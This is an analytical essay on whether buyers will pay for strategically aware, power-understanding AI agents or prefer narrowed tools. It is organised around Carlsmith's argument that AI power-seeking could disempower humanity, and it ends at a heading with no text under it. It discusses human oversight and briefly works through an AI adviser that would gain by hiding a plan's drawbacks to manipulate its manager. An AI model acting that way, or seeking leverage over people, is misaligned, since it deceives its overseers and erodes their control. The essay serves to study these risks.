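# Commercial Incentives to Deploy Strategically Aware AI over Deliberately Narrowed Systems

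## What strategic awareness is and how a system can be narrowed

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) decide how much a system knows and how much it may do without a person's approval. A company can buy software that only forecasts a price, or it can give a general-purpose AI model a goal, an email account and a budget, and let it work out whom to approach and what to obtain first. Such an agent needs some understanding of who depends on whom and of what it could do with more resources.

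Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a six-premise argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His second premise is that people will have strong incentives to build systems that make plans and understand power. If buyers prefer or settle for systems without that understanding, this premise is weaker, and so is the argument.

An invented case helps to keep the terms apart. A pump manufacturer buys aluminium castings from a handful of foundries, and its purchasing department is considering three products:

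- A *price predictor* takes past prices and returns a forecast for the next quarter. A human buyer does the rest.
- A *purchasing workflow* puts a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time) inside a fixed sequence. The model reads incoming quotes, ranks them and drafts an order, and a manager approves it.
- A *free purchasing agent* runs on the same frontier model, but the manufacturer gives it an aim, say reliable castings at the lowest cost over three years. It may court foundries, bring in a new one to loosen the hold of the old ones, and book capacity before a rival does.

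### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He calls them APS systems.

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at a high level, confer significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones, as long as together they automate the task more or less fully. He does not require human-level ability at every task, and he concedes that some systems that meet his definition might not be very threatening. Still, an agent that bought castings about as well as a decent purchasing manager would not meet it, no matter how freely the agent operated.

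Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Carlsmith's main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to choose actions whose outcomes score well by some criteria. A machine can use any algorithm, as long as it fits this description closely enough that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming the description is true. The objectives need not be long-term, and even a system that can only answer questions may qualify. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, qualifies, and as far as Carlsmith could tell, various self-driving cars do too. A thermostat does not qualify, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it produces the plan as a way of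 choosing outputs that promote its objectives.

An agentic planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's two test questions are what would happen if the system had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware system could answer these about as well as a person can, using the same models it plans with. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the board. Carlsmith thought self-driving cars lack it too, since they seemed to him to combine route planning over a limited map with short-range predictions of behaviour on the road, though he said he had not investigated this.

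A strategically aware system must therefore plan with its knowledge of power, not just have it. Carlsmith makes this point about models like GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor of 2020, and it settles most of the purchasing case. The price predictor neither plans nor knows anything about power. The workflow is harder to classify. Its frontier model could probably write a competent memo on what happens to a foundry that sells most of its output to one customer, and give a fair answer to both test questions. But ranking quotes does not require that knowledge, and ordinary code decides what happens next. The workflow as installed is therefore not strategically aware, or only faintly so, although the model inside it has much of what strategic awareness takes. Faint awareness can't be ruled out because the model might weigh such things while it ranks, and Carlsmith does not assume that an observer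 can easily tell when a system is planning.

The free purchasing agent is strategically aware to a substantial degree. To do its job well, it must represent what leverage over a foundry would bring, and it acts on that representation. Whether it is also an APS system depends on how capable it is.

Other writers use "strategic awareness" more narrowly. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels and calls the fourth "strategic awareness". At that level, a system reasons about what its outputs mean for its own future existence, modification or deployment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses Carlsmith's property alongside situational awareness, which it explains as a system knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. Both usages are mainly about the system's knowledge of itself, whereas Carlsmith's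 also covers power over foundries, voters or rivals. A model's ability to distinguish a safety test from real use is thus poor evidence of its skill as a negotiator, and a manufacturer has no obvious reason to pay for that ability.

### Where the incentives premise stands

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the argument but gives its premises convenient labels. With those labels, Carlsmith's claims about the period up to 2070 run roughly as follows:

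1. **Possibility.** It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment Difficulty.** It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. **Power-Seeking.** Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, which Carlsmith puts at more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
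5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it (Thorstad drops the conditions for his own purposes). For Incentives, the only condition is that APS systems are possible and affordable to build, so someone who doubts that the technology will ever work can still accept the premise. Evidence that present agents are too clumsy to run a purchasing department bears at least partly on Possibility, because it leaves open what the manufacturer would buy if the agents worked. Incentives also doesn't imply that the systems would be dangerous, which the later premises address. The conclusion doesn't strictly require Incentives, because Carlsmith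 allows that somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Carlsmith also uses the word "incentive" more broadly than people ordinarily do. Suppose people will pay a lot for tables, and the only way, or the cheapest way, to make one is from flammable wood. In his sense, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much, or more, for fire-resistant ones. He needs this broad sense because he has three reasons to expect APS systems. He gives the most weight to their usefulness, but he also argues that available techniques may make them the cheapest way to get abilities people want, and that planning and awareness may arise as by-products of sophistication.

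The manufacturer may want only well-ranked quotes. If the cheapest system that ranks them well also happens to plan with an understanding of leverage and rivalry, the manufacturer's spending gives developers an incentive to build strategically aware systems, whatever its purchasing department would have preferred. A survey in which customers ask for predictable, limited tools does not refute the claim that this incentive exists, since those customers may find no such tool at the price. Strong sales of capable agents also do not show that anyone values strategic awareness, because customers may be buying the agents only for their output, such as a table of ranked quotes.

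### Ways of narrowing a system

A narrowed system is one that somebody has chosen to give less knowledge, a shorter planning horizon or less freedom to act than available technology allows. A manufacturer that relied on a price predictor before frontier models existed had not chosen to limit anything, so the long commercial history of simple software is weak evidence that buyers like narrowed systems. Carlsmith similarly concedes that the systems of 2021 lacked planning or strategic awareness partly because nobody could build anything else, but says their character might still be a clue to which systems will be in demand.

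Somebody who wants a narrowed system can limit the trained model itself or confine a broadly capable one. The price predictor is a narrowed model if the manufacturer chose it over something more capable, and the purchasing workflow is a narrowed deployment. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, built a similar distinction into a scheme for governing AI agents at ExxonMobil. They grade what an agent can do from C1 to C5, and what the company permits it to do from A1 to A5. An agent's capability limits what it may be permitted to do, and risk, reversibility and accountability determine how far below that limit it operates.

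In this scheme, market forecasting with only a time-series model rates C1, the lowest capability level. The model in the purchasing workflow might rate C4, for multi-step planning and tool use, while the workflow limits it to A2, where an agent advises and people act, or A3, where it acts under supervision. The free agent would need A4, where people set goals and constraints in advance but don't approve individual steps. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, and they describe their own data engineering agent, which the company allows to do less than it is capable of. Their prediction comes from one cautious industrial firm. It also concerns only what agents are permitted to do, and an agent with little permission to act can still have a great deal of strategic understanding.

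Narrowed deployments are easier to undo than narrowed models. The manufacturer could turn the workflow into the free agent with new permissions and some engineering, but it would need a different model to widen the price predictor.

Limits on knowledge come closest to removing strategic awareness itself. Carlsmith discusses specialised systems, such as one skilled at a particular kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy. He thinks such a system would be much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer, but he adds that a specialised system can still be an APS system. A purchasing agent skilled only in castings, for example, may still plan with a good understanding of its own position and everyone else's. Withholding information at the point of use, for instance by hiding the foundries' financial accounts from the agent, is weaker still, since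 a capable model may infer what it was not shown.

Giving a system a short planning horizon removes much of its reason to use its strategic understanding, but not the understanding itself. An agent that seeks only the best terms on today's order has no reason to support a second foundry at a loss this year, even if it could explain why a patient buyer would. Carlsmith expects short-horizon planners to have weaker incentives to acquire resources or deceive people when the benefit comes late. But he warns that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

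An AI agent's freedom to act depends on at least two things, its tools and its autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate the tools, which determine what an agent can do, from autonomy, which they define as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but can do little, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback can do more but has low autonomy. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they describe five versions of a research assistant with the same model, tools and request, in which the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

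A system can also be restricted to a fixed sequence of steps, which takes most of the planning away from the model. Engineers at the AI developer Anthropic distinguish workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the model, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) draws much the same distinction and suggests that systems which merely execute predefined workflows may need little oversight. An approval rule, by contrast, leaves the planning to the model. If the manufacturer required a signature for every action of the free purchasing agent, the agent would still plan using its picture of who depends on whom, and would then wait for the signature.

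Published figures on "agents" seldom separate these restrictions. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a high score may be no guide to how much user involvement the agent needs. Strategic awareness is distinct from both autonomy and capability.

Whether a system counts as narrowed also depends on where one draws its boundary. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with separate modules. One predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another generates plans, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks it into tasks. The combined system plans for the company's earnings with strategic awareness, even though no single module pursues them. Similarly, a manufacturer that connected its price predictor to a plan generator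 and an ordering tool could end up with the free purchasing agent, despite having bought only narrowed parts.

### What it would mean for narrowed systems to lose

The claim that narrowed systems will lose to strategically aware ones can be read in at least three ways, each of which needs different evidence. The literal reading, that nobody will build narrowed systems any more, is hard to believe for price forecasting, and Carlsmith does not predict it. He expects any APS systems to arrive alongside many kinds of non-APS systems, which may also have large effects.

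A milder reading is that narrowed systems keep part of the market and strategically aware ones take the rest. The manufacturer, for example, would use the workflow for bolts and cardboard and the free agent for castings. Revenue and adoption figures can be evidence for or against this reading if they show which kind of system customers bought.

Narrowed systems could also keep nearly all the business without handling the tasks that confer the most power. They might process 95% of the manufacturer's orders while the free agent handles the one negotiation that determines who gets a foundry's scarce capacity. Across an economy, the equivalent tasks are those in Carlsmith's definition of advanced capabilities, such as research and political or military strategy.

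This last reading matters most for the argument about catastrophe. Carlsmith describes the world in which his premise is false as one where non-APS systems are "basically the only game in town", so the premise can be true even if narrowed systems outsell everything else, provided that APS systems do the powerful tasks. He leaves open how many such tasks it would take for the incentives to count as "strong", and he grants that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. Market share is easier to measure, but it is relevant to the premise only to the extent that it shows who or what does the work that brings power.

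## The view that buyers will pay for strategic awareness

The case for expecting strategically aware systems to get the work that brings power starts from what that work involves. Carlsmith, who relies mainly on the usefulness of these systems, would take substantial comfort from learning that they had no unique use. His argument comes to four steps:

1. Many of the tasks people want AI to do require choosing actions by their likely outcomes.
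2. These tasks involve other agents, including people, who have aims of their own.
3. A system does better among other agents if it understands what is going on and recognises the routes open to it, including the available levers of real-world power.
4. People who want AI to pursue business, military or political objectives will therefore have an incentive to build, or pay for, systems with that understanding.

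His examples of such tasks are creating and selling profitable products, running scientific experiments, and achieving political and military goals. Many of their subtasks, such as gathering information, communicating with stakeholders and managing resources, have the same structure. Planning helps most in complex, unfamiliar environments with little opportunity for trial and error.

Suppose the pump manufacturer's best foundry raises its prices by 8%. The purchasing workflow ranks the new quote below a rival's and drafts an order to the rival. The free purchasing agent might notice that the foundry has just lost its largest customer and needs volume more than a high price. It could then offer a three-year commitment in return for the old price and priority access to the foundry's capacity. To find that deal, the agent has to represent what the foundry stands to lose and what leverage the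 commitment would give the manufacturer. If such deals come up often and the workflow keeps missing them, the purchasing department has a reason to pay more for the agent, even if nobody there knows the concept of strategic awareness.

Carlsmith writes that the tasks people want done plausibly contain many "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes". Leaving these holes unfilled would make AI safer but substantially less useful.

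### How far the argument reaches

Agentic planning means choosing actions by their outcomes, and AlphaGo does it without any strategic awareness. The presence of other agents doesn't change this much. AlphaGo has an opponent and a self-driving car has to deal with other road users, but neither has to know what it could do with more computing power. The case for strategic awareness in particular therefore depends on the claim that a system is more useful if it understands the ways it could influence the world.

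Carlsmith defends that claim in a single paragraph, where he says that strategic awareness seems closely related to a basic capacity to understand what is going on. That is plausible, but how close the relation is depends on the task. A system that schedules deliveries has to understand that a lorry may arrive late, but it doesn't need to represent what control over the haulage company would bring. The claim is much more convincing for the casting negotiation, and more convincing still for a military campaign, which is directly about gaining and using power.

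Even if strategic awareness is useful, buyers will pay for it only if it is worth the price and they have no cheaper source of it. The manufacturer already employs a purchasing manager who may well know which foundry is desperate for orders. She could handle the strategy herself and leave the quotes to the workflow. Carlsmith allows for arrangements where people perform some of the sub-tasks, including oversight, but he expects pressure against them because people will increasingly slow the process down as the systems around them become faster and more sophisticated.

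The benefit also depends on the system doing what its buyer intended. According to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a document on the argument about APS systems, people might deploy such a system while unsure that it is safe mainly because the upsides may be very large if it behaves well, especially under strong competition. An unsure buyer has to discount those upsides by the chance that the system behaves badly.

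Carlsmith himself has doubts, because people often assume that an AI system will need the same abilities humans use to do a task, and his impression is that such predictions have a poor track record. For example, one might have expected complex programming or the strategy game StarCraft to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear to him whether the systems that did these things planned at all. Driving might also have seemed to require a big-picture understanding of events.

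### What reviewers made of the premise

Carlsmith puts the probability of the Incentives premise at 80%, given that APS systems are feasible. This is mostly because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for a variety of tasks. His other two reasons, available techniques and by-products of sophistication, also contribute, so the figure isn't purely a forecast of what buyers value. The other 20% mostly reflects the possibility that combining planning and strategic awareness isn't very useful, even for tasks that seem to call for both.

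Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, commissioned reviews of his report, and several reviewers gave their own probabilities. The forecaster Eli Lifland put the premise at 90%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment surveyed 21 superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions, and their median was also 90%.

These reviewers agree about incentives but disagree about most of the rest of the argument. Lifland's figures for the six premises multiply to a 30% chance of catastrophe by 2070, while the superforecasters put it at 1%. They differ mainly over what happens once the systems are in use. Lifland gave a 90% chance that the systems would seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and an 80% chance that this would grow until it disempowered humanity. The superforecasters gave 25% and 5%. Someone can thus think the whole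 argument very probably fails and still accept the premise about incentives more readily than Carlsmith does.

Nate Soares, another reviewer, called Carlsmith's original overall estimate of 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He gave no separate figure for incentives and went straight from an 85% chance that APS systems become feasible to the difficulty of aligning them. This suggests he did not see demand as a serious obstacle.

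Ben Garfinkel raised the objection that bears most directly on usefulness. He compared two versions of AlphaGo. One searches through possible continuations before it moves, which he called planning. The other plays whatever move its trained network produces, without searching. Garfinkel thought that with enough training, the version without search could still play as well as people do, although its underlying cognition would be different. Carlsmith replied that a network might run something like simulations internally, and Garfinkel granted that this was conceivable in a network with a huge number of layers. If Garfinkel is right, a customer can buy a system that plays excellently without planning, and the same might be true of a system that handles purchasing.

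The reviewers' figures also concern incentives in Carlsmith's broad sense, so a forecaster could give the premise 90% and still expect most customers to be indifferent to strategic awareness, or even to dislike it.

### Why tools might turn into agents

An older essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Branwen, 2016, since updated), reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of automation. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who later co-founded Open Philanthropy, that advanced AI could remain a tool like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best options but leaves the user to act. In the terms used here, such a system is usually a narrowed deployment, with little freedom to act. Branwen argues, for two reasons, that users of agents will outcompete users of tools.

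Branwen's economic argument is that agents act better, partly because they don't have to wait for people. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, implies that if human decisions take up a share *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In his example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so even infinitely fast software could only double its speed. A rival system with no person in the loop doesn't have this limit. The better the software gets, the more there is to gain from removing the person, even if the replacement is worse in some other respect.

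Human involvement can also reduce quality. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly chose among moves the program suggested. According to Branwen, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors that the opposing program could exploit, including clicking on the wrong square. Humans came to contribute little beyond preparing openings.

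Both examples rest on Branwen's claim that users want to be at their destination, and that good directions are only a substitute for that. He concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

The pressure to act faster depends on the business. A trading firm may lose its whole advantage in a fraction of a second. If the pump manufacturer takes six weeks to negotiate a casting contract and the manager takes one day to approve it, removing her saves about 2% of the time. Speed alone gives the manufacturer hardly any reason to switch from the workflow to the free agent, so the agent would have to negotiate better to justify the switch.

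Branwen also argues that agents learn better than tools. Statisticians know that a fixed experiment wastes effort. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop it with a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Experimenters who direct extra measurements to the quantities that prove hard to estimate can gain 50% or more over an even allocation. Branwen finds the same advantage throughout machine learning, where neural networks improve when they can select which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to train on. A system that makes such choices gets more from the same data and hardware, so he expects the best agents to be more intelligent than the best tools, as well as more convenient.

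In the manufacturer's case, the price predictor learns only from the past prices it receives. An agent could ask a foundry for quotes at three volumes and work out from them how much of the foundry's cost is fixed.

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents cannot be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act and simply answer questions, so the best agent should at least match the best tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to benefit from its exploration. A manufacturer could still be worse off with an agent if it loses a foundry's goodwill while the agent is exploring.

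Nearly all of this is evidence for agency rather than strategic awareness. The trading system, the chess program and an aircraft's autopilot, another of Branwen's examples, can do their jobs without modeling what would happen if they resisted being switched off. A network that selects its next training example has agency in his sense without representing any people. Branwen comes closer to supporting strategic awareness when he argues that an algorithm can do more if it can model and control more layers of its environment. Those layers include the people who grant or refuse it data, money and access. But he does not show that ordinary commercial tasks require modeling or controlling those people. Carlsmith quotes Branwen's passage about what users want to support his own argument, but the passage supports the part about planning much better than the part about power.

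### A growth model of tools and agents

Sytsma (2025) tries to quantify this disagreement in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND. He models an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two extreme scenarios. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that only make people more productive. In Agent World, AI systems do any human work at least as well as people, and firms can create more of them by buying computing hardware.

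The two worlds produce output by nearly the same formula:

- Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)
- Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of ω people. Sytsma sets α, the weight on capital, at 0.35. If there are as many agents as people and each agent does the work of one person, effective labour doubles and output rises by about 57%, with capital and technology unchanged. Tool World can double its labour only by doubling the number of people, which would take about a century at the 0.7% annual growth he assumes for 2025.

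A similar difference appears in research, which drives technology in both worlds. Tools raise each human researcher's output by 10% to 90%. Agents add researchers, each doing the work of one to twenty people, and their number grows with investment in hardware. A large and growing research workforce matters a great deal because new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities:

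| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's, by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and by 2.6 at the median. In 2045 it is on average about 3.6 times as large, but some runs with explosive growth raise that average. A gap of 2.6 points, compounded over twenty years, would make it only about 1.7 times as large.

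Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In these runs, computing power was scarce and agents were hardly better than people. Sytsma's equations may also have contributed, since the one for research in Agent World leaves out the boost that tools give to human researchers. A real firm with access to agents could keep using tools wherever they worked better.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how Sytsma defines his two worlds. Human population growth limits Tool World by construction, so, as he notes, Agent World's faster growth is unsurprising. He also assumes that agents are safe, that they can fully replace human workers and that the transition causes no disruption. He presents the result as an upper bound on the economic benefit, and even so he finds that the safety benefit needed to justify staying with tools is not enormous. Depending on society's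 aversion to risk, a benefit worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 output would offset Agent World's advantage up to 2045.

The model also combines general capability and autonomy into one measure. It represents agents as units of labour and has no variable for strategic awareness. A cautious manufacturer might confine a highly capable general AI system to a fixed workflow, but that arrangement fits neither of the two worlds in the model.

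Sytsma writes that his results show substantial economic incentives towards autonomous AI, but they show what an economy might gain rather than what any one firm would earn. No firm in the model decides whether agents are worth buying. He instead treats the share of output that goes into computing hardware as uncertain and draws it from a range of 0.3% to 10%. The largest gains appear only when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, which no single buyer can bring about. Much of the benefit comes from new ideas, which spread to firms that never paid for them.

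A firm can also gain more than the economy does. If the free purchasing agent secures a foundry's last spare capacity before a competitor does, the manufacturer may profit even though the foundry casts no more parts than before. An agent that understands leverage and rivalry has an advantage in such contests, but a model of total output doesn't capture what a firm would pay to win them. Market experiments that compare the earnings of more and less capable agents come closer to measuring this.

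## The view that bounded systems can do the work and keep their customers

To win a foundry's last spare capacity, the pump manufacturer needs a good plan and a way to carry it out. A single system acting freely could supply both, but so might several limited ones. One could judge how badly the foundry needs orders, another could work out possible offers, and a third could draft the contract once the purchasing manager has chosen an offer. If this arrangement works about as well as the single system and causes fewer surprises, the manufacturer has little reason to give it up.

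K. Eric Drexler developed this idea most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected developers to produce a growing range of AI services. He was responding to a common expectation that the search for more useful AI must end in an "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), meaning a single system with general abilities that improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

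### Drexler's services

In his summary of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a service as delivering a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The bounds apply to the task rather than to the system's knowledge. In a 2018 talk, Drexler gave the example of a program that translates better because it can draw on history, chemistry and a great deal of information about human motives. The program still only takes in one string of characters and returns another. It has much of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires, but it doesn't use it to plan.

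Developing new services is itself a service, so nobody needs to foresee every service. If the manufacturer wants software that checks foundries' accounts for signs of distress, a development service could train a new system or combine existing ones. Drexler calls the collection "comprehensive" because together the services could do any task, though no single one could do them all.

His argument that AGI agents would add little of value runs roughly as follows:

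1. People value AI systems for the services they provide, and care about scope, quality, reliability and the cost of getting them.
2. No single service needs every competence an AI system could have.
3. Demand for new services does call for a general ability to develop new competences, but development services can supply this from outside the product.
4. An agent that contained all the competences and improved itself would therefore offer no extra services, and it would be harder to build and riskier to use.

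Drexler grants that scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions will encourage people to build AGI agents, but he denies that military or economic competition requires such agents.

The fourth step follows almost by definition, since a comprehensive set of services is assumed to do whatever a general agent can. The commercial question is whether assembling services costs more, or works less well, than buying one system that does everything. Shah doubted that services would be the better choice, because in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had tended to outperform structured ones. General models have since taken over much of the work of specialised products. But a company can also give a general model bounded jobs, so the bounds could remain even if general models replace specialised ones.

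Drexler accepts agents as one kind of product among many, and counts self-driving cars among the agents people will want. Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments are aimed at self-improving or "unbounded" agents, which Carlsmith's own premise isn't about. The free purchasing agent doesn't rewrite itself, and its aim covers one kind of part over three years, so Drexler's argument gives the manufacturer no particular reason to avoid it.

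Drexler expects "great demand" for engineering design systems that can model the outside world, make plans and discuss them with people. His case therefore supports limiting how long a system plans and how much it may do, but it gives buyers little reason to want a system that understands less.

### What human oversight costs

Branwen's argument for agents relied partly on the delay people cause. Drexler answers by separating three roles people can play. Those who participate in a process act inside it and may slow it down. Those who guide it set objectives and judge results, and those who monitor it watch for trouble and can step in. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the main loop, so they need not delay it.

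However, Drexler makes this argument about basic AI research, such as work on algorithms and training methods. He explicitly sets aside applications that directly affect the world, and buying castings is one of these. He makes two other arguments about applications.

The first argument is that oversight is part of what the customer pays for. An engineering design is good only if it is what people want, so finding out what they want is part of designing it. Similarly, a purchasing manager who says her firm would rather pay 3% more than depend on a foundry with a bitter labour dispute gives the system information it needs. Her involvement takes time but improves the result.

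The second concerns the difference between tactical and strategic decisions. Drexler accepts that speed will favour direct AI control in missile defence and high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and they have higher stakes and less clear criteria. He argues that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and let a person choose. A hurried decision maker could even pick one on instinct.

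People can also approve fast responses in advance. Drexler gives the example of United States nuclear strategy, which provides for immediate counterstrikes but is revised by planners over years and decades. The purchasing manager could authorise a three-year offer, up to a set price, to be sent as soon as a good foundry loses a major customer.

If Drexler is right, the pressure to remove people is weakest in the decisions that bring the most power, which would be an important limit on Branwen's argument. But a manager who chooses among strategic options still needs a person or model to produce them, and the options will be better if that source understands leverage. Drexler's arrangement keeps authority with people but leaves much of the strategic understanding in the machine. In the purchasing case, it would be a narrowed deployment, and the manufacturer might pay a lot for the strategic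 model inside it.

Drexler also predicts that senior decision makers will want to keep their authority. This is plausible, but he offers it as a judgement about people in power and doesn't test it against purchasing decisions.

There is a further difficulty with systems that only advise, because an adviser can manipulate the person it advises. Suppose plan A would save the manufacturer $400,000, but the manager has only a 50% chance of accepting it if the system describes it honestly. Plan B would save $250,000, and she has a 90% chance of accepting it. An adviser that aims at results in the world compares

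- plan A: 0.5 × $400,000 = $200,000
- plan B: 0.9 × $250,000 = $225,000

and recommends B. Worse, it could do better still by recommending A and hiding the drawbacks that make her hesitate. Drexler proposes optimising advice for its results *on condition that the client accepts it*. The adviser then compares $400,000 with $250,000 and recommends A. The chance of acceptance has dropped out of the calculation, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating her.

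He concedes that the market may not reward this design. If vendors compete for demand, the most appealing advice may sell best even when it is harmful, much as false news can attract attention. Bounded advisers might then keep their customers by flattering them.

### How much agency buyers would choose

Carlsmith himself, drawing heavily on an unpublished document by Ben Garfinkel, lists several reasons why an automated economy might do without planning and strategic awareness. Tasks such as translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting human responses don't seem to need either property, at least at current levels of performance. Specialised workers have advantages in many settings, and specialised systems may have less need to plan. Developers could also choose other designs because planning systems are risky or might deserve moral concern, although Carlsmith expects some actors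 to ignore both considerations.

His warning against inferring how machines work from how humans work adds to this case. A squirrel that buries nuts for the winter looks as if it is planning, but it may not be. A human buyer gets a discount by working out what a foundry's owner fears. Software might get the same discount by using a statistical pattern in when foundries cut their prices, without representing anyone's fears or what the manufacturer would gain from exploiting them.

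In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, accepts that there is demand for goal-directed systems but questions how far it goes. She explains that these systems are attractive because the user can hand over an objective, and nobody has to work out what it requires and ask the system for each piece of work.

But goal-directedness comes in degrees. Grace places the utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores highest on some fixed measure, at the far end. What she calls weak pseudo-agents are much less goal-directed. They make a desired outcome more likely without searching for novel ways to bring it about. She imagines one made of a huge number of if-then rules, which could reliably tidy a house and would have no tendency to start pursuing tidiness more consistently.

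Grace's economic argument starts from a premise common among people worried about AI, that a powerful maximiser causes great harm if its goal is slightly wrong. If so, weaker versions of the same problem should trouble ordinary customers, because they can't state exactly what they want. More agency saves them effort but produces more unwelcome surprises. The most profitable level of agency is the one beyond which the added surprises would outweigh the effort saved, and she sees no reason to think it is very high.

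She adds that buyers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. An agent that bluffs a foundry into a ruinous contract may look like a success to the manufacturer.

To support the argument, Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways, though she calls this point minor and anecdotal. It is evidence about predictability rather than strategic awareness, since an employee can follow every rule and still know who holds power in the company and how to win them over.

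The same distinction limits Grace's whole objection. She sketches a future in which she is right, where some AI systems try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They make strategic plans, consider their comparative advantage and forecast business dynamics, but they don't try to take over the universe for Walmart's sake. Such systems would probably be strategically aware by Carlsmith's definition, which doesn't require a planner to maximise anything. Grace's future may well be safer than the one Carlsmith fears, but customers in it would still be buying strategically aware systems.

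Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that her objections either have answers in existing work or do not apply to a slightly different version of the argument. Carlsmith's version seems to avoid her objection on this point. Her other objection, that a qualitative argument cannot show whether the economic forces towards goal-directedness are strong enough, is harder to answer. It applies equally to her own suggestion that opposing forces might outweigh them.

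Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by looking at how organisations adopt technology. Their median forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is a world with advanced AI where people and organisations remain in control, and where controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's jobs. They argue that poorly controlled AI is bad business. If the free purchasing agent promised a foundry twice the volume the manufacturer could use, the manufacturer would have to pay for the mistake, so it has a selfish reason to limit the agent even if it doesn't care about humanity's future.

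In slides on the same argument, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and points out that evaluations of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. This favours narrowed deployments, because a manufacturer can't do much with raw capability, and the permissions, checks and interfaces around the model may be most of what makes it worth buying.

The incentive is strongest where the buyer is harmed by errors and notices them. It also favours control, but a controlled system can still be strategically aware. A purchasing department, for example, may want a well-supervised agent that understands bargaining leverage. Surveys of how firms deploy agents can show how closely firms supervise them, but not how much the agents understand.

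The "normal technology" view can allow for AI eventually becoming more than a tool. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant reads Narayanan as expecting a gradual path to agents that could run a whole company without human input. According to the discussion, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. On this reading, he disagrees with more alarmed writers mainly about speed, and bounded systems keep their customers for longer, but not necessarily permanently.

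### Proposals to leave agency out

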